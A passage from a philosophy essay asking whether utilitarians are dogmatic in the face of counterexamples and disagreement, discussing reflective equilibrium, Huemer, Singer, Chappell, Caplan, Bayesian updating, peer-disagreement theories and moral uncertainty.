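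Fantl also admits that his advice is complete only for people who can tell whether they have the relevant knowledge. A utilitarian might say she can ignore the surgeon case because she knows her theory is true. A deontologist might say she can ignore arguments for utilitarianism because she knows the surgeon must not kill Chuck. Fantl's principle favours whichever of them really knows, but they disagree about which of them that is.

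### Confidence, commitment and unpopular opinions

"Dogmatism" is also the name of an unrelated theory of perception, which James Pryor defended in 2000. On his view, if you seem to see a hand, you are justified in believing that it is there without first proving that your eyes are reliable or that you aren't a brain in a vat. The theory is about how people can acquire justified beliefs, and someone who accepts it can still give up such a belief as soon as she learns that the hand is made of wax.

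A person can be highly confident without being dogmatic. An astronomer can be almost certain that the earth goes round the sun and still be ready to change her mind if careful observations showed otherwise. As Vulich says, overwhelming evidence justifies great confidence, so nobody needs to be dogmatic to have it. Dogmatism can also come without confidence. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* describes Bill, who has to jump from the thirteenth floor of a burning building. He half believes he has the nerve, and refuses to think about the height in case he loses that belief.

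Philosophers disagree about whether an open-minded person can have no doubt. Jonathan Adler compared such a person to a factory inspector who fully believes each product is sound but still makes spot checks because she knows the factory sometimes makes mistakes. Khorasanee replies that if half the products were faulty, she couldn't be sure of any particular one. By the same reasoning, a fault rate of 1% should leave her 99% sure rather than certain.

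Holding a view for a long time isn't dogmatic either. Singer has been a utilitarian for more than fifty years. For most of that time, he thought that people's lives go well when they get what they want. In 2014, he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek published *The Point of View of the Universe*, which defends hedonism instead. This shows that he can change his mind about a central part of his theory after defending it for decades, though it doesn't prove that he would ever give up utilitarianism itself.

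People can also *disagree with common opinion* without being dogmatic. Around 1785, when English law punished sex between men with death, Bentham wrote an essay arguing that it should not be a crime. He considered and answered the claims that it weakened men, reduced the population and made men indifferent to women. He never published the essay, but most of his contemporaries would have rejected its conclusion. Many would have done so without considering his arguments, which would have been dogmatic by Battaly's definition.

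### A checklist for both sides

People notice dogmatism more easily in their opponents than in themselves, partly because closed-minded people are less likely to notice that they are closed-minded. The questions below are for both critics and defenders of utilitarianism. One bad answer is weak evidence of dogmatism, since anyone can be tired or in a hurry, but a pattern of bad answers over several years is much stronger evidence.

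1. *Does she state the objection fairly?* The economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "Ideological Turing Test", which people pass if they can explain an opposing view so well that others take them for supporters of it. Passing isn't enough, though. Khorasanee imagines someone who masters Einstein's general theory of relativity in order to explain it to others, with no intention of letting it affect his own beliefs.
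2. *Does she answer its strongest form?* A utilitarian who says only that people would find out about the surgeon has not answered a critic who stipulates that nobody will. A critic who complains that utilitarians must calculate before every choice has not answered those who use the theory only as a criterion of rightness.
3. *Can she say what would change her mind?* She doesn't need to name an experiment. She might say that she would become less confident if she studied an argument for a long time, found every step convincing and still couldn't see a flaw. "Nothing" is a bad answer about a disputed moral theory, though a perfectly good one about whether two and two make four.
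4. *Does she treat like evidence alike?* If she trusts her intuition about the child in the pond, she needs a reason to distrust her intuition about the surgeon. A critic who rejects utilitarianism because of one repugnant verdict should be as strict with her own theory.
5. *Does her confidence move in both directions?* Suppose she is 80% sure of her theory and about to read a new objection, which she thinks is as likely to be strong as weak. If finding it weak would raise her confidence to 85%, finding it strong should lower it to 75%, because the two results have to average out at 80%. If weak objections make her more confident and strong ones make no difference, she isn't weighing them.

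## Is it dogmatic to keep utilitarianism in the face of counterexamples?

A counterexample shows that certain claims can't all be true. In the case of the surgeon, there are three:

1. Utilitarianism is true.
2. Killing Chuck would produce more wellbeing than any alternative.
3. Killing Chuck would be wrong.

Most critics reject the first claim. Utilitarians who argue that the killing would destroy trust in hospitals reject the second, and those who accept that the killing would be right reject the third. Rejecting any one of the three leaves a consistent position, so a utilitarian isn't dogmatic merely because she keeps her theory and gives up her judgment about Chuck. Whether she is dogmatic depends on how she decided which claim to give up.

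### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers usually decide whether to keep a theory by *reflective equilibrium*, a method that Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). You start with your *considered judgments*, the ones you make when you are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. You then look for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, you revise one or the other until they all fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* treats biting the bullet, or keeping the principle and giving up the judgment, as one way of using the method.

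When a principle conflicts with a judgment about a particular case, people sometimes revise the principle and sometimes the judgment. Suppose Mara believes that she must always keep her promises, and then comes across an injured cyclist on her way to a lunch she promised to attend. She will probably trust her judgment that she should stop, and change the principle. A nineteenth-century voter who believed that people should have a say in the laws they live under, but also that women shouldn't vote, did better to keep the principle and change the judgment.

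In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, you make only small changes to the judgments you started with. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, which Rawls and the philosopher Norman Daniels preferred, you also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology. Any of your judgments may then change, even your firmest convictions, which Rawls called "provisional fixed points". The narrow method leaves little room for utilitarianism, but someone could reach it by the wide one.

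Daniels added that the background theories used to support a principle need some support of their own, apart from the judgments the principle was meant to fit. By the same standard, a utilitarian can't dismiss her horror at the surgeon just because her theory implies it is mistaken. She needs a separate reason to think that such feelings mislead us.

A well-known weakness of reflective equilibrium is that careful people can end up with different beliefs. Critics add that someone who began with a firm belief in killing at random could make everything else fit it. Scanlon replies that reaching equilibrium doesn't guarantee that your beliefs are justified. When two people disagree, we have to find where their reasoning diverged and ask who made the better choice. So a utilitarian can't defend her view just by saying that her beliefs are consistent.

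### The case for trusting intuitions

The American philosopher Michael Huemer rejects utilitarianism because of its counterexamples. He says you have an *intuition* when something seems true as you think about it and you haven't inferred it from anything else. *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of his book *Ethical Intuitionism*, defends the principle that we may trust appearances unless we have some reason to doubt them.

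One objection is that we can check intuitions only by using more intuitions. Huemer answers that the same is true of memory, observation and reasoning. If you doubt your memory of a phone number, you can look it up, but you have to remember where you wrote it down. Bryan Caplan, discussing Huemer's textbook on the site Econlib in 2021, added that even mathematicians rely on memory, because by the last line of a proof they have to trust that the earlier lines were correct.

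Huemer, whom Bentham's Bulldog quotes in *All My Writings On Utilitarianism*, thinks this leaves utilitarians with a dilemma. If they reject intuitions, they have no reason to believe that enjoyment is better than suffering, or that anyone else's suffering matters. If they accept intuitions, they should count the one about Chuck as evidence against their theory, along with many others that are just as strong and widespread.

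In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer gives four reasons to doubt intuitions: they conflict with each other, they vary between cultures, evolution may have produced them whether or not they are true, and people's interests and feelings distort them. These reasons apply to some intuitions more than others. Evolution favors parents who feel a special duty to their own children, so that intuition is suspect. There is less reason to doubt that if health is better than wealth, and wealth is better than fame, then health is better than fame, because nobody gains from believing it.

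He thinks the best case for utilitarianism would start from formal principles like that one, show that rival theories conflict with them, and then explain away the intuitions that support the rivals. He considers this much better than calling all intuitions bad and accepting every counterintuitive conclusion. "On some days, I feel sympathetic to that," he writes, but he loses that sympathy when he remembers the case of the organ harvesting doctor.

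### The case for discounting them

Singer is far more suspicious of our judgments about cases. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he describes an experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people about an adult brother and sister who slept together once, used two kinds of contraception and came to no harm. Most people said at once that it was wrong, then gave reasons, such as the danger of inbreeding, that the story had already ruled out. Many still said it was wrong after withdrawing every reason they had offered.

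Joshua Greene studied a puzzle about a runaway trolley heading for five people. In one version, you can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people say you should. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into its path, and most people say you shouldn't. Philosophers had looked for a principle to justify the difference, such as that pushing the stranger uses him as a means. In a third version, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley will stop only because it hits a man lying on the loop. Throwing the switch then uses him as a means too, but most people still approve.

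Greene suspected that people have a stronger emotional reaction to killing someone with their bare hands. He scanned people's brains while they considered both kinds of case, and the hands-on cases produced more activity in areas associated with emotion. The minority who approved of hands-on killing took longer to answer, as though they had to overcome a first reaction, and showed more activity in areas associated with reasoning. Singer concluded that we recoil from pushing someone off the footbridge because our ancestors could kill only at close range. He thought it made no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or only in the last two hundred years.

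Later research has weakened the idea that careful thought leads people to utilitarian answers. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 results from 14,003 people. The experiments had either encouraged careful thinking or hindered it, for example by distracting or hurrying people. The overall effect was in the direction Greene's theory predicts, but it wasn't statistically significant. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, found in three experiments that thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but had no reliable effect on their sensitivity to consequences. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes a study in which the slowest answers came from people who refused to act in impersonal cases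 like the switch, which Greene's theory doesn't obviously explain.

Some evidence still favours Greene. Bentham's Bulldog cites a 2021 study by Fornasier and other psychologists, which found that people who reason more tend to give more utilitarian answers. But these people may differ from others in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes how the same kind of people think.

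Singer's argument could hold even if Greene's wider theory fails, because it depends only on the claim that we judge the two trolley cases differently for a reason that doesn't matter morally. But even if that claim is true, it wouldn't tell us which judgment to change. We could decide that it is right to push the stranger, or that it is wrong to throw the switch. Thomson, who helped make these cases famous, argued in 2008 that a bystander may not throw the switch.

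A 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, found that the order and wording of such cases affected professional philosophers' judgments too, and that expertise in the subject didn't protect them. Both utilitarians and their critics therefore have reason to be less sure of their intuitions.

### Does debunking hit utilitarians too?

Animals that hate pain avoid injury and leave more offspring, so evolution would have made us think pain is bad whether or not it is. Huemer explains why this worry doesn't apply to eyesight. We can't explain how seeing tigers helped our ancestors survive without mentioning real tigers, but we can explain how believing in a duty to feed their children helped them without assuming that there is such a duty. We can also explain why they thought suffering was bad without assuming that it is.

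Singer answers part of this objection. He accepts that "five deaths are worse than one" may be an intuition, but argues that evolution doesn't explain it, because natural selection favours concern for relatives and people who return favours, and gives us little concern for humanity at large. He thinks the judgment is closer to Sidgwick's axiom that one person's good matters no more than another's, which he regards as a product of reason.

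This is a good defence of impartiality, but impartiality alone isn't a reason to prevent deaths. Singer also needs the belief that death or suffering is bad, which evolution easily explains. Nor does impartiality distinguish utilitarians from their rivals, since a Kantian can believe that everyone matters equally and conclude that nobody may kill Chuck. A utilitarian can reply that although evolution made us dislike toothache, anyone who has had it can see that it is bad. That seems right, but a deontologist can say the same about murdering Chuck, and we can't tell from evolution which of them is mistaken.

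Chappell therefore argues that utilitarians have the better intuitions. In *Utilitarianism and Reflective Equilibrium* (2022), a reply to Huemer, he suggests that we are largely reacting to the surgeon's recklessness, which utilitarians condemn too. He finds it harder to excuse what deontology implies about what matters. It seems "completely wild" to him that keeping a deathbed promise could matter more than the lives of many innocent people. One reader asked whether a deontologist could call Chappell's own claims wild too. Chappell agreed that anyone can bite a bullet, and that no argument will move a person who isn't bothered by what her view implies. But he added that philosophers usually try to weaken an objection before biting the bullet, as he had tried to do.

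Some judgments about cases do favour utilitarians. The philosopher Caspar Hare imagines a footbridge case in which each of the six people is inside a suitcase and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge raises each person's chance of survival from 1 in 6 to 5 in 6, so all six would want you to push. Unlike the policy that Chuck might have agreed to in advance, pushing is in everyone's interests at the moment you act. Huemer recommends Hare's paper as a challenge to deontologists like himself.

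### How far should a counterexample move you?

Probabilities help show what a reasonable response looks like. Suppose Mara is undecided and gives utilitarianism a probability of 0.5. She then considers the surgeon case, and killing Chuck seems clearly wrong to her. She thinks she had a 0.9 chance of having this intuition if utilitarianism is false. If it is true, she puts the chance at 0.6, because people who recoil from killing usually do more good, and parents would teach the feeling anyway.

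To update, she multiplies each theory's probability by the chance that she would have the intuition if that theory were true. That gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for utilitarianism and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for its rivals, so her new confidence in utilitarianism is 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.4. Her confidence keeps falling as she considers other cases if her intuitions about them are equally strong and independent of each other, though someone who began with more confidence in utilitarianism would end with more.

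| Independent intuitions against utilitarianism | Confidence if she starts at 0.5 | Confidence if she starts at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.54 |

These intuitions are probably not independent. If one general aversion to harming people for others' benefit produces all five, then Mara should have expected the other four as soon as she noticed the first, whichever theory is true. The other four would then add no evidence, and her confidence should stay at 0.4. The intuitions are probably only partly dependent, though, because an aversion to harm could explain both the surgeon and the footbridge but not why people dislike the repugnant conclusion. Intuitions that favor utilitarianism also count. If Hare's suitcases support utilitarianism as strongly as the surgeon counts against it, the two cancel out.

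A utilitarian whose credence in her theory falls from 0.9 to 0.54 after considering counterexamples can keep the theory without being dogmatic. She would be dogmatic if she refused to lower her credence. She can't avoid lowering it by choosing whatever probabilities suit her, since she would need a reason to think she would be just as likely to have the same intuitions if her theory were true as if it were false.

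Bentham's Bulldog tries to give such a reason in *A Bayesian Analysis Of When Utilitarianism Diverges From Our Intuitions*. There are countless possible cases, and human intuitions have often been wrong, so we should expect even the true theory to clash with some of them. He infers that the clashes aren't evidence against utilitarianism. But this doesn't follow, because clashes we would expect if utilitarianism were true can still be much more likely if another theory is true.

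His own analogy supports the opposite conclusion. He imagines a device that answers 90% of maths problems correctly. One equation agrees with the device on 88 problems out of 100, and another agrees on all 100. He says we should trust the first, since we would expect the device to make about ten mistakes. But where the equations disagree, the device has a 0.9 chance of giving the second equation's answer if that equation is right, and at most a 0.1 chance if it is wrong. The device gives the second equation's answer on all twelve of these problems, which would be overwhelming evidence for that equation.

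He avoids this by adding that the twelve problems are unusually hard, that the device does worse on hard problems, and that the second equation was only an attempt to copy the device's answers. The argument depends entirely on these additions, so it succeeds only if our intuitions are especially unreliable in the cases where utilitarians reject them, or if rival theories merely restate our intuitions.

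### The joint statement on the repugnant conclusion

A clash with intuition also counts for little if every rival theory has one that is just as bad. Many specialists now think this about the repugnant conclusion. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, a group of 29 philosophers, economists and demographers, published a joint statement in *Utilitas* in 2021 titled *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agreed that a theory of population can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of research. Their reasons differed, as some think the conclusion is true and others are unsure.

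The signatories claim only that the repugnant conclusion isn't enough to disqualify a theory, not that it does a theory no harm. They aren't a random sample of philosophers. They include MacAskill, Ord and Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, and all three belong to the effective altruism movement, which could lose an argument for protecting the far future if total utilitarianism fell out of favour. But the signatories' position doesn't depend on sympathy for utilitarianism. Huemer, who rejects utilitarianism, has also defended the repugnant conclusion, and says that every theory of population has at least one highly counterintuitive consequence.

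If Mara would find something repugnant in the correct theory of population, whichever theory that is, then finding something repugnant in total utilitarianism should barely change her confidence in it. This reasoning doesn't apply to the surgeon case, because many deontologists have theories on which killing Chuck is wrong, though their theories have other problems.

### Reverse-engineered answers

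Caplan complains that many utilitarians don't really let their theory decide anything. He was responding to a reader who quoted Scott Alexander, a blogger and self-described utilitarian who had admitted that he accepts the theory only when it matches his intuitions or when he can "hack it" to match them. The reader thought that most utilitarian answers to counterexamples start from the desired verdict and work back to an explanation. In a second post on Econlib, Caplan agreed and described most so-called utilitarians as "moderate deontologists in denial". He thought the habit also damages social science, because one of the easiest ways to save the theory is to adopt implausible beliefs about the facts.

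Huemer is harsher. *Two Intuitionist Insights* quotes him as saying that "virtually all nonintuitionists are hypocritical", because they condemn intuitionists for believing whatever seems right to them but do the same themselves. In the same post, Caplan adds that consequentialists are the worst offenders. He says they demand arguments instead of intuitions, but after thirty years of philosophy he has yet to hear a non-circular argument for their own view.

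The surgeon case shows how serious the charge of dogmatism is. A utilitarian who says there is a 1% chance of a scandal that would lead to 1,000 deaths has chosen numbers that give the ordinary verdict. One way to test her is to ask how likely a scandal would be if the surgeon could save five people, and then if he could save fifty. If her estimate rises with the number of patients, although nothing has made the secret harder to keep, she is choosing it to fit the verdict.

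The charge of dogmatism is fair against utilitarians who fail such a test. It doesn't apply to those who accept the surgeon's act when he really is certain, as Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog both do. Critics also shouldn't call a utilitarian dishonest when she agrees with common sense and dogmatic when she doesn't, because then no answer could satisfy them.

Hoel gives a different reason to think that utilitarians accept too much. Replying to readers of his essay, he granted that every moral theory may have repugnant implications, but argued that some are worse than others and much easier to reach. A Kantian runs into trouble when a murderer comes to the door asking where a friend is hiding. A utilitarian is always looking for chances to trade one person's wellbeing for a greater gain in another's, as a trader looks for price differences, so she keeps reaching repugnant conclusions in ordinary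 life.

Hoel is right that degrees matter. If Mara thought she had a 0.1 chance of finding a verdict that repugnant if utilitarianism were true, and a 0.9 chance if it were false, one such verdict would cut her confidence in utilitarianism from 0.5 to 0.1. He is less convincing about ordinary life, because although utilitarians do face demands for money every day, the cases in which they would have to approve of murder are at least as contrived as the murderer at the door.

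Another form of the charge goes back to Williams's complaint that utilitarians would find it *obvious* that Jim should shoot a villager. Chappell replies that utilitarianism obviously implies this verdict, but the verdict need not be obvious, because the theory itself may be true without being obvious. If a utilitarian is 70% confident in her theory, and thinks there is an even chance that Jim should shoot if it is false, she should be only 85% confident that he should shoot.

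The reply shows that a utilitarian doesn't have to be certain about hard cases, but not that actual utilitarians are suitably modest. Chappell says he gives no more than a trivial probability to deontology, though he gives considerable weight to milder departures from utilitarianism, such as partiality towards one's family. He is very confident that deontology is false, but he has at least published his reasons rather than refusing to engage.

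### Two exchanges

Bentham's Bulldog's reply to Huemer does well on the first half of the checklist. He quotes Huemer's dilemma and says which side he accepts: intuitions are evidence, but those about general principles are often more reliable. He then answers Huemer's counterexamples one by one. On the surgeon, he says that real killers would be reckless, but he also argues that the surgeon should kill Chuck even when nothing can go wrong.

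He does worse at treating similar evidence the same way. He attributes our intuition about the surgeon to an emotional reaction to the word "murder". But one of his arguments against rights uses an equally strange case in which aliens can relieve their own torture by secretly touching the legs of 100 million people. He expects readers to find it obvious that the aliens may do this. If intuitions about bizarre cases are untrustworthy, he needs to explain why we should trust this one.

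The most worrying passage concerns examples he hadn't yet worked through. He had "strong confidence that careful reflection will reveal a justification" for his theory's verdict, because it always had before. Past success is some evidence, but anyone who is sure of the result before reflecting is likely to stop at the first justification that seems adequate. He was more open when commenting on *Utilitarianism Debate with Michael Huemer* (2022), Chappell's account of a discussion the blogger had hosted. There he wrote that if 99% of people who had considered the issues in depth agreed with Huemer, this would be some reason to defer to them. In the post, Chappell similarly says that his own intuitions overwhelmingly favour utilitarianism but adds, "maybe I'm idiosyncratic".

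The critic is Caplan, and his opponent is again Huemer, who had written in his textbook that utilitarianism "is not a crazy view" and that he was growing more sympathetic to it. Caplan called it "utterly crazy", because it requires comfortable people to give away most of their money. A reader pointed out that any moral theory can be very demanding in some situations, and Caplan answered that utilitarianism is demanding in almost all of them. The same reader assumed that Caplan would forbid a father to steal from Bill Gates to pay for his dying child's treatment. Caplan said he wouldn't, because he allows people to violate rights when the benefits vastly exceed the costs. Kant held that a crew may not throw cargo overboard to save a sinking ship, and Caplan was tempted to call that view equally crazy.

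Caplan's answers to Huemer's strongest points are weaker. Huemer described two acts that seem wrong separately but fine together. Suppose one act would cost Anya 1 unit of wellbeing and give Basilio 2, and another would cost Basilio 1 and give Anya 2. A deontologist may forbid each act by itself, yet doing both leaves each of them 1 unit better off. Caplan suggested assuming that both consent. Huemer replied that Anya might refuse because she would prefer only the act that benefits her, which would leave the puzzle unsolved.

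Caplan also appeals to common sense selectively. He thinks that killing the one man in the trolley problem would be murder, and that saving five others doesn't justify it. Huemer pointed out that most people approve of throwing the switch. He also cited a similar real case from 2003, when railway officials diverted 31 runaway freight cars heading for central Los Angeles to a less populated area, where the cars derailed. Huemer thinks the officials were right, and guesses that Caplan would have had to let the train go on. Caplan may have good reasons to reject the common judgment here, but a utilitarian who rejects the common judgment about Chuck is doing the same thing.

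Caplan doesn't say what would make him think better of utilitarianism. Huemer is more responsive to arguments on both sides. He has published paradoxes that raise problems for his own moderate deontology, claims only that its problems are "the least bad", and still thinks that the surgeon must not kill Chuck.

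## Should disagreement among philosophers lower a utilitarian's confidence?

Chappell and Huemer have debated utilitarianism in public and answered many of each other's examples, but they still disagree about whether the surgeon may kill Chuck. Each might wonder whether the other's opinion is itself a reason for doubt. When two careful people weigh the same arguments and reach opposite answers, at least one of them has made a mistake, and neither has an obvious right to assume it was the other.

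### How philosophers divide

In autumn 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the PhilPapers Survey, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed it. About four in five of those invited worked in English-speaking countries. Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one answer to a question. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives these figures for the 1,741 who answered the question about moral theories:

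| Theory | Accept or lean towards it | Accept or lean towards it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |

The remaining 33.8% did not choose just one of the three. About 15% of respondents combined two or more of them, and most of the others gave an answer outside the list, such as pluralism. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept a common complaint that the options they offered were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive.

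Fewer than 30.6% of respondents are utilitarians, because some consequentialists aren't utilitarians, but the survey doesn't show how many fewer. The footbridge case offers a clue, since 532 respondents leaned towards consequentialism but only 382 would push the man. So at least 150 consequentialists did not choose the usual utilitarian answer.

Philosophers who specialise in ethics are split in about the same proportions as other philosophers. They also rarely change their minds. Among people who took part in both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, support for consequentialism fell by about four percentage points and support for virtue ethics rose by about four, but support for most other views changed by less than two.

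No later poll of the whole profession seems to exist. *Bioethicists Today* (2024) covers only American bioethicists and reports that their moral theories predict their views on practical issues. In July 2026, Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe were running a new study of philosophers' intuitions about thought experiments (The Experimental Philosophy Blog, 2026).

Utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics are all minority views among philosophers, so this disagreement counts against a confident deontologist as much as against a confident utilitarian. More than two thirds of philosophers reject utilitarianism, but 68% don't lean towards deontology and 63% don't lean towards virtue ethics. Someone who gave up utilitarianism because most philosophers reject it couldn't consistently adopt either of the other two.

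Votes on particular cases are less even than the vote on theories. Respondents opposed pushing the man off the footbridge by 56% to 22%, a worse result for utilitarians. But they favoured throwing the switch by 63% to 13%, so a deontologist who thinks the bystander may not throw it is in a smaller minority than utilitarians who would push the man.

Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that these percentages show which views are true, because it isn't clear that philosophers tend to converge on the truth. Whether one philosopher's opinion should influence another's is a separate question.

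### Moving towards a peer

An *epistemic peer* is someone as well informed and as good at reasoning about a question as you are. On *conciliatory* views, you should become less confident when you learn that a peer disagrees with you. On *steadfast* views, you may sometimes stay as confident as you were, or lower your confidence by less, because the evidence can still favour your side.

Suppose Mara gives utilitarianism a probability of 0.8, while her colleague Omar, whom she considers a peer, gives it 0.3. On the simplest conciliatory view, the *equal weight view*, they should both move to the midpoint, 0.55.

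Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view with a horse race. You and a friend are equally good judges of close finishes. You think horse A won, and she is just as sure that horse B did. If you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right, then after 100 such disagreements you could conclude, without checking any results, that you had been right in about 70 of them and were the better judge. That would be absurd, so you should think you are no more likely to be right than she is.

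Elga doesn't recommend always splitting the difference. If you work out that your share of a modest restaurant bill is $28, and your friend says $280, you can trust your own answer. You would have said beforehand that if one of her answers seemed insane to you, she had probably made the mistake. (David Christensen, who also defends conciliation, had used a similar case.) But if she finds your answer equally insane, and each of you has been wrong about half the time in such disputes, you should give her answer the same weight as yours. This matters for moral philosophers, who often find their opponents' conclusions incredible. Chappell reacted this way to deontology and Caplan to utilitarianism, so neither reaction is much evidence about which theory is right.

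Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that on the equal weight view, the quality of the arguments stops mattering. Suppose the evidence for some claim supports a probability of only 0.3, but two peers misjudge it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. If they average their opinions, both end up at 0.8, which is then the reasonable opinion on the equal weight view. Kelly finds it hard to believe that two people can make a belief reasonable by combining their mistakes.

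He prefers the *total evidence view*, on which the original arguments and the opinions of peers both count. In Mara's dispute with Omar, the result depends on who judged the arguments correctly:

| What the arguments really support | Equal weight view | Total evidence view |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as Mara thinks | Both move to 0.55 | Both end up between 0.55 and 0.8 |
| 0.3, as Omar thinks | Both move to 0.55 | Both end up between 0.3 and 0.55 |

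Kelly thinks Mara should become a little less confident even if she has judged the arguments perfectly. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to one colleague after another, all of whom mistakenly call it unsound. She could reasonably be almost certain before she showed it to anyone, but it would be unreasonable to stay that certain after the whole profession had disagreed with her, because her colleagues' opinions are evidence even though they are misleading.

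Kelly's view is harder to apply than Elga's, because Mara doesn't know which row of the table she is in. She can find out only by judging the arguments again, and Omar's disagreement is a reason to doubt how well she judges them. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* goes further and argues that steadfast views either don't apply to real peers or are "just dogmatic". That is a fair criticism of someone whose confidence doesn't change at all, but Kelly tells Mara to become less confident whichever row she is in.

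Conciliatory views have had a largely negative reception, according to *More hope for conciliationism*. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that people who accept the equal weight view should therefore doubt it. If Mara is 0.9 confident in the view and meets a peer who is 0.1 confident in it, she should drop to 0.5, which leaves her much less reason to use it in her dispute with Omar.

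Mara and Omar may also both be reasonable. In the 2020 survey, 70% of respondents thought two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19% thought they can't. Kelly agrees with the majority, but his example involves a small gap, between someone with 0.7 confidence and someone with slightly less. It is harder to believe that the same arguments make both 0.8 and 0.3 reasonable.

On either view, the number of peers matters. Elga thinks that if 99 peers have independently assessed a question, their opinions should far outweigh yours. Kelly accepts that as the number of peers grows, their opinions can outweigh the original arguments almost completely. But philosophers learn from the same teachers and read the same papers, so 1,785 respondents provide much less evidence than 1,785 independent judges would. Philosophers are also so divided over moral theories that even if they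 had judged independently, their opinions would leave Mara unsure rather than convince her of a rival theory.

### Who is a peer about morals?

You can check whether a friend is as good at long multiplication as you are by looking at her past answers, but Elga thinks you can rarely do this in moral disputes. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They also disagree about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and how important rights are. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. Elga defines a peer as someone you think is as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagree, so Beth isn't Ann's peer on this subject, however clever she is.

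Mara could say the same about Omar. She thinks he is wrong about promises, about killing and letting die, and about whether the numbers count, so she might see no reason to expect him to be right about the surgeon. But Omar thinks she is wrong about all of these. If each judges the other by their own views, each will find the other incompetent, and neither will learn anything.

Elga considers the objection that Ann should treat the whole cluster of questions as one disagreement and give Beth's view equal weight. He replies that once Ann sets aside so much of her moral outlook, she has no definite opinion left about how reliable Beth is, so the equal weight view doesn't determine what she should believe. This reply means Ann doesn't have to suspend judgment, but it doesn't give her a reason to think she is the better judge.

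Sarah McGrath drew a more sceptical conclusion in a 2008 paper on moral disagreement and expertise. She argued that you don't know a controversial claim if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. Many people's beliefs about contested moral questions fail this test, and on this view neither Mara nor Omar knows whether utilitarianism is true. Fantl's defence of ignoring misleading arguments works only for people who have such knowledge, so it wouldn't help either of them.

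Real disputes between philosophers are usually shallower than Ann and Beth's. Huemer and Chappell both use intuitions as evidence, think suffering is bad and accept that numbers matter, and Huemer has defended the repugnant conclusion. Elga says that when people share a good deal of their outlook, the equal weight view does require them to give each other's opinions significant weight. So Huemer and Chappell each have more reason to move towards the other's view than towards that of a stranger who shares none of their starting points. The same goes for a classical utilitarian and a prioritarian, who disagree about little except whether to give extra weight to the badly off.

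Another way out would be to ask an expert. McGrath compares moral experts with weather forecasters. We can find out which forecasters are reliable by waiting to see whether it rains, but we have no independent way to check who is right about killing one person to save five. Philosophers can check for some signs of reliability, such as knowing the literature, reasoning consistently and correcting mistakes. These tests rule out some bad judges, but many utilitarians and deontologists pass them.

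We also can't pick out the experts by how they live. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, on matters such as voting, giving to charity and answering students' emails. The ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some issues, but they did not clearly behave better than both other groups on any issue. This is weak evidence about expertise, since a doctor who smokes may still know that smoking is harmful.

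Many people also find it odd to defer about morals at all. It sounds sensible to say "I don't understand the statistics, but the experts say this vaccine works", but strange to say "I can't see anything wrong with killing Chuck, but the experts say it's wrong". One explanation is that we want people to understand why an act is wrong, not merely believe that it is. Philosophers seem reluctant to defer on other subjects too. LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) summarises a paper in which Lewis Ross describes them as notoriously sceptical about deferring to each other's work. *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference* warns that automatic deference to a small group of ethicists can itself lead to "dogmatism and parochialism".

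Taking a peer's opinion as evidence is different from deferring to her. Mara can listen to Omar's arguments, remain unconvinced, and still lower her confidence in utilitarianism from 0.8 to 0.65 because someone she respects finds them convincing. For the same reason, Omar should become less sure that utilitarianism is false.

### Defending a theory without acting on it alone

Suppose Mara's confidence in utilitarianism ends up at 0.6. She can still write articles defending it, as a barrister can make the best case for a client whose innocence she doubts. Philosophers probably learn more if some of them develop each theory as far as they can than if everybody adopts a compromise position. But she should be honest about how confident she is, and the position she defends in a seminar doesn't determine what she should do in an operating theatre.

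In their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*, William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose that people who are unsure which moral theory is true should treat that uncertainty much as they treat uncertainty about facts. A theory's *choiceworthiness* score for an act measures how strong the reasons for the act are if that theory is true. The act's *expected choiceworthiness* is the sum of its scores from each theory, each multiplied by your confidence in that theory. They propose choosing the act with the highest total.

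Suppose Mara is the surgeon and nobody will ever find out what she does. She is 0.6 confident in utilitarianism, on which killing Chuck to save five people scores 4, the net number of lives saved. She is 0.4 confident in a rights theory, on which killing him is a wrong that scores −50. Not killing him scores 0 on both theories.

- *Killing Chuck*: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−50) = 2.4 − 20 = −17.6
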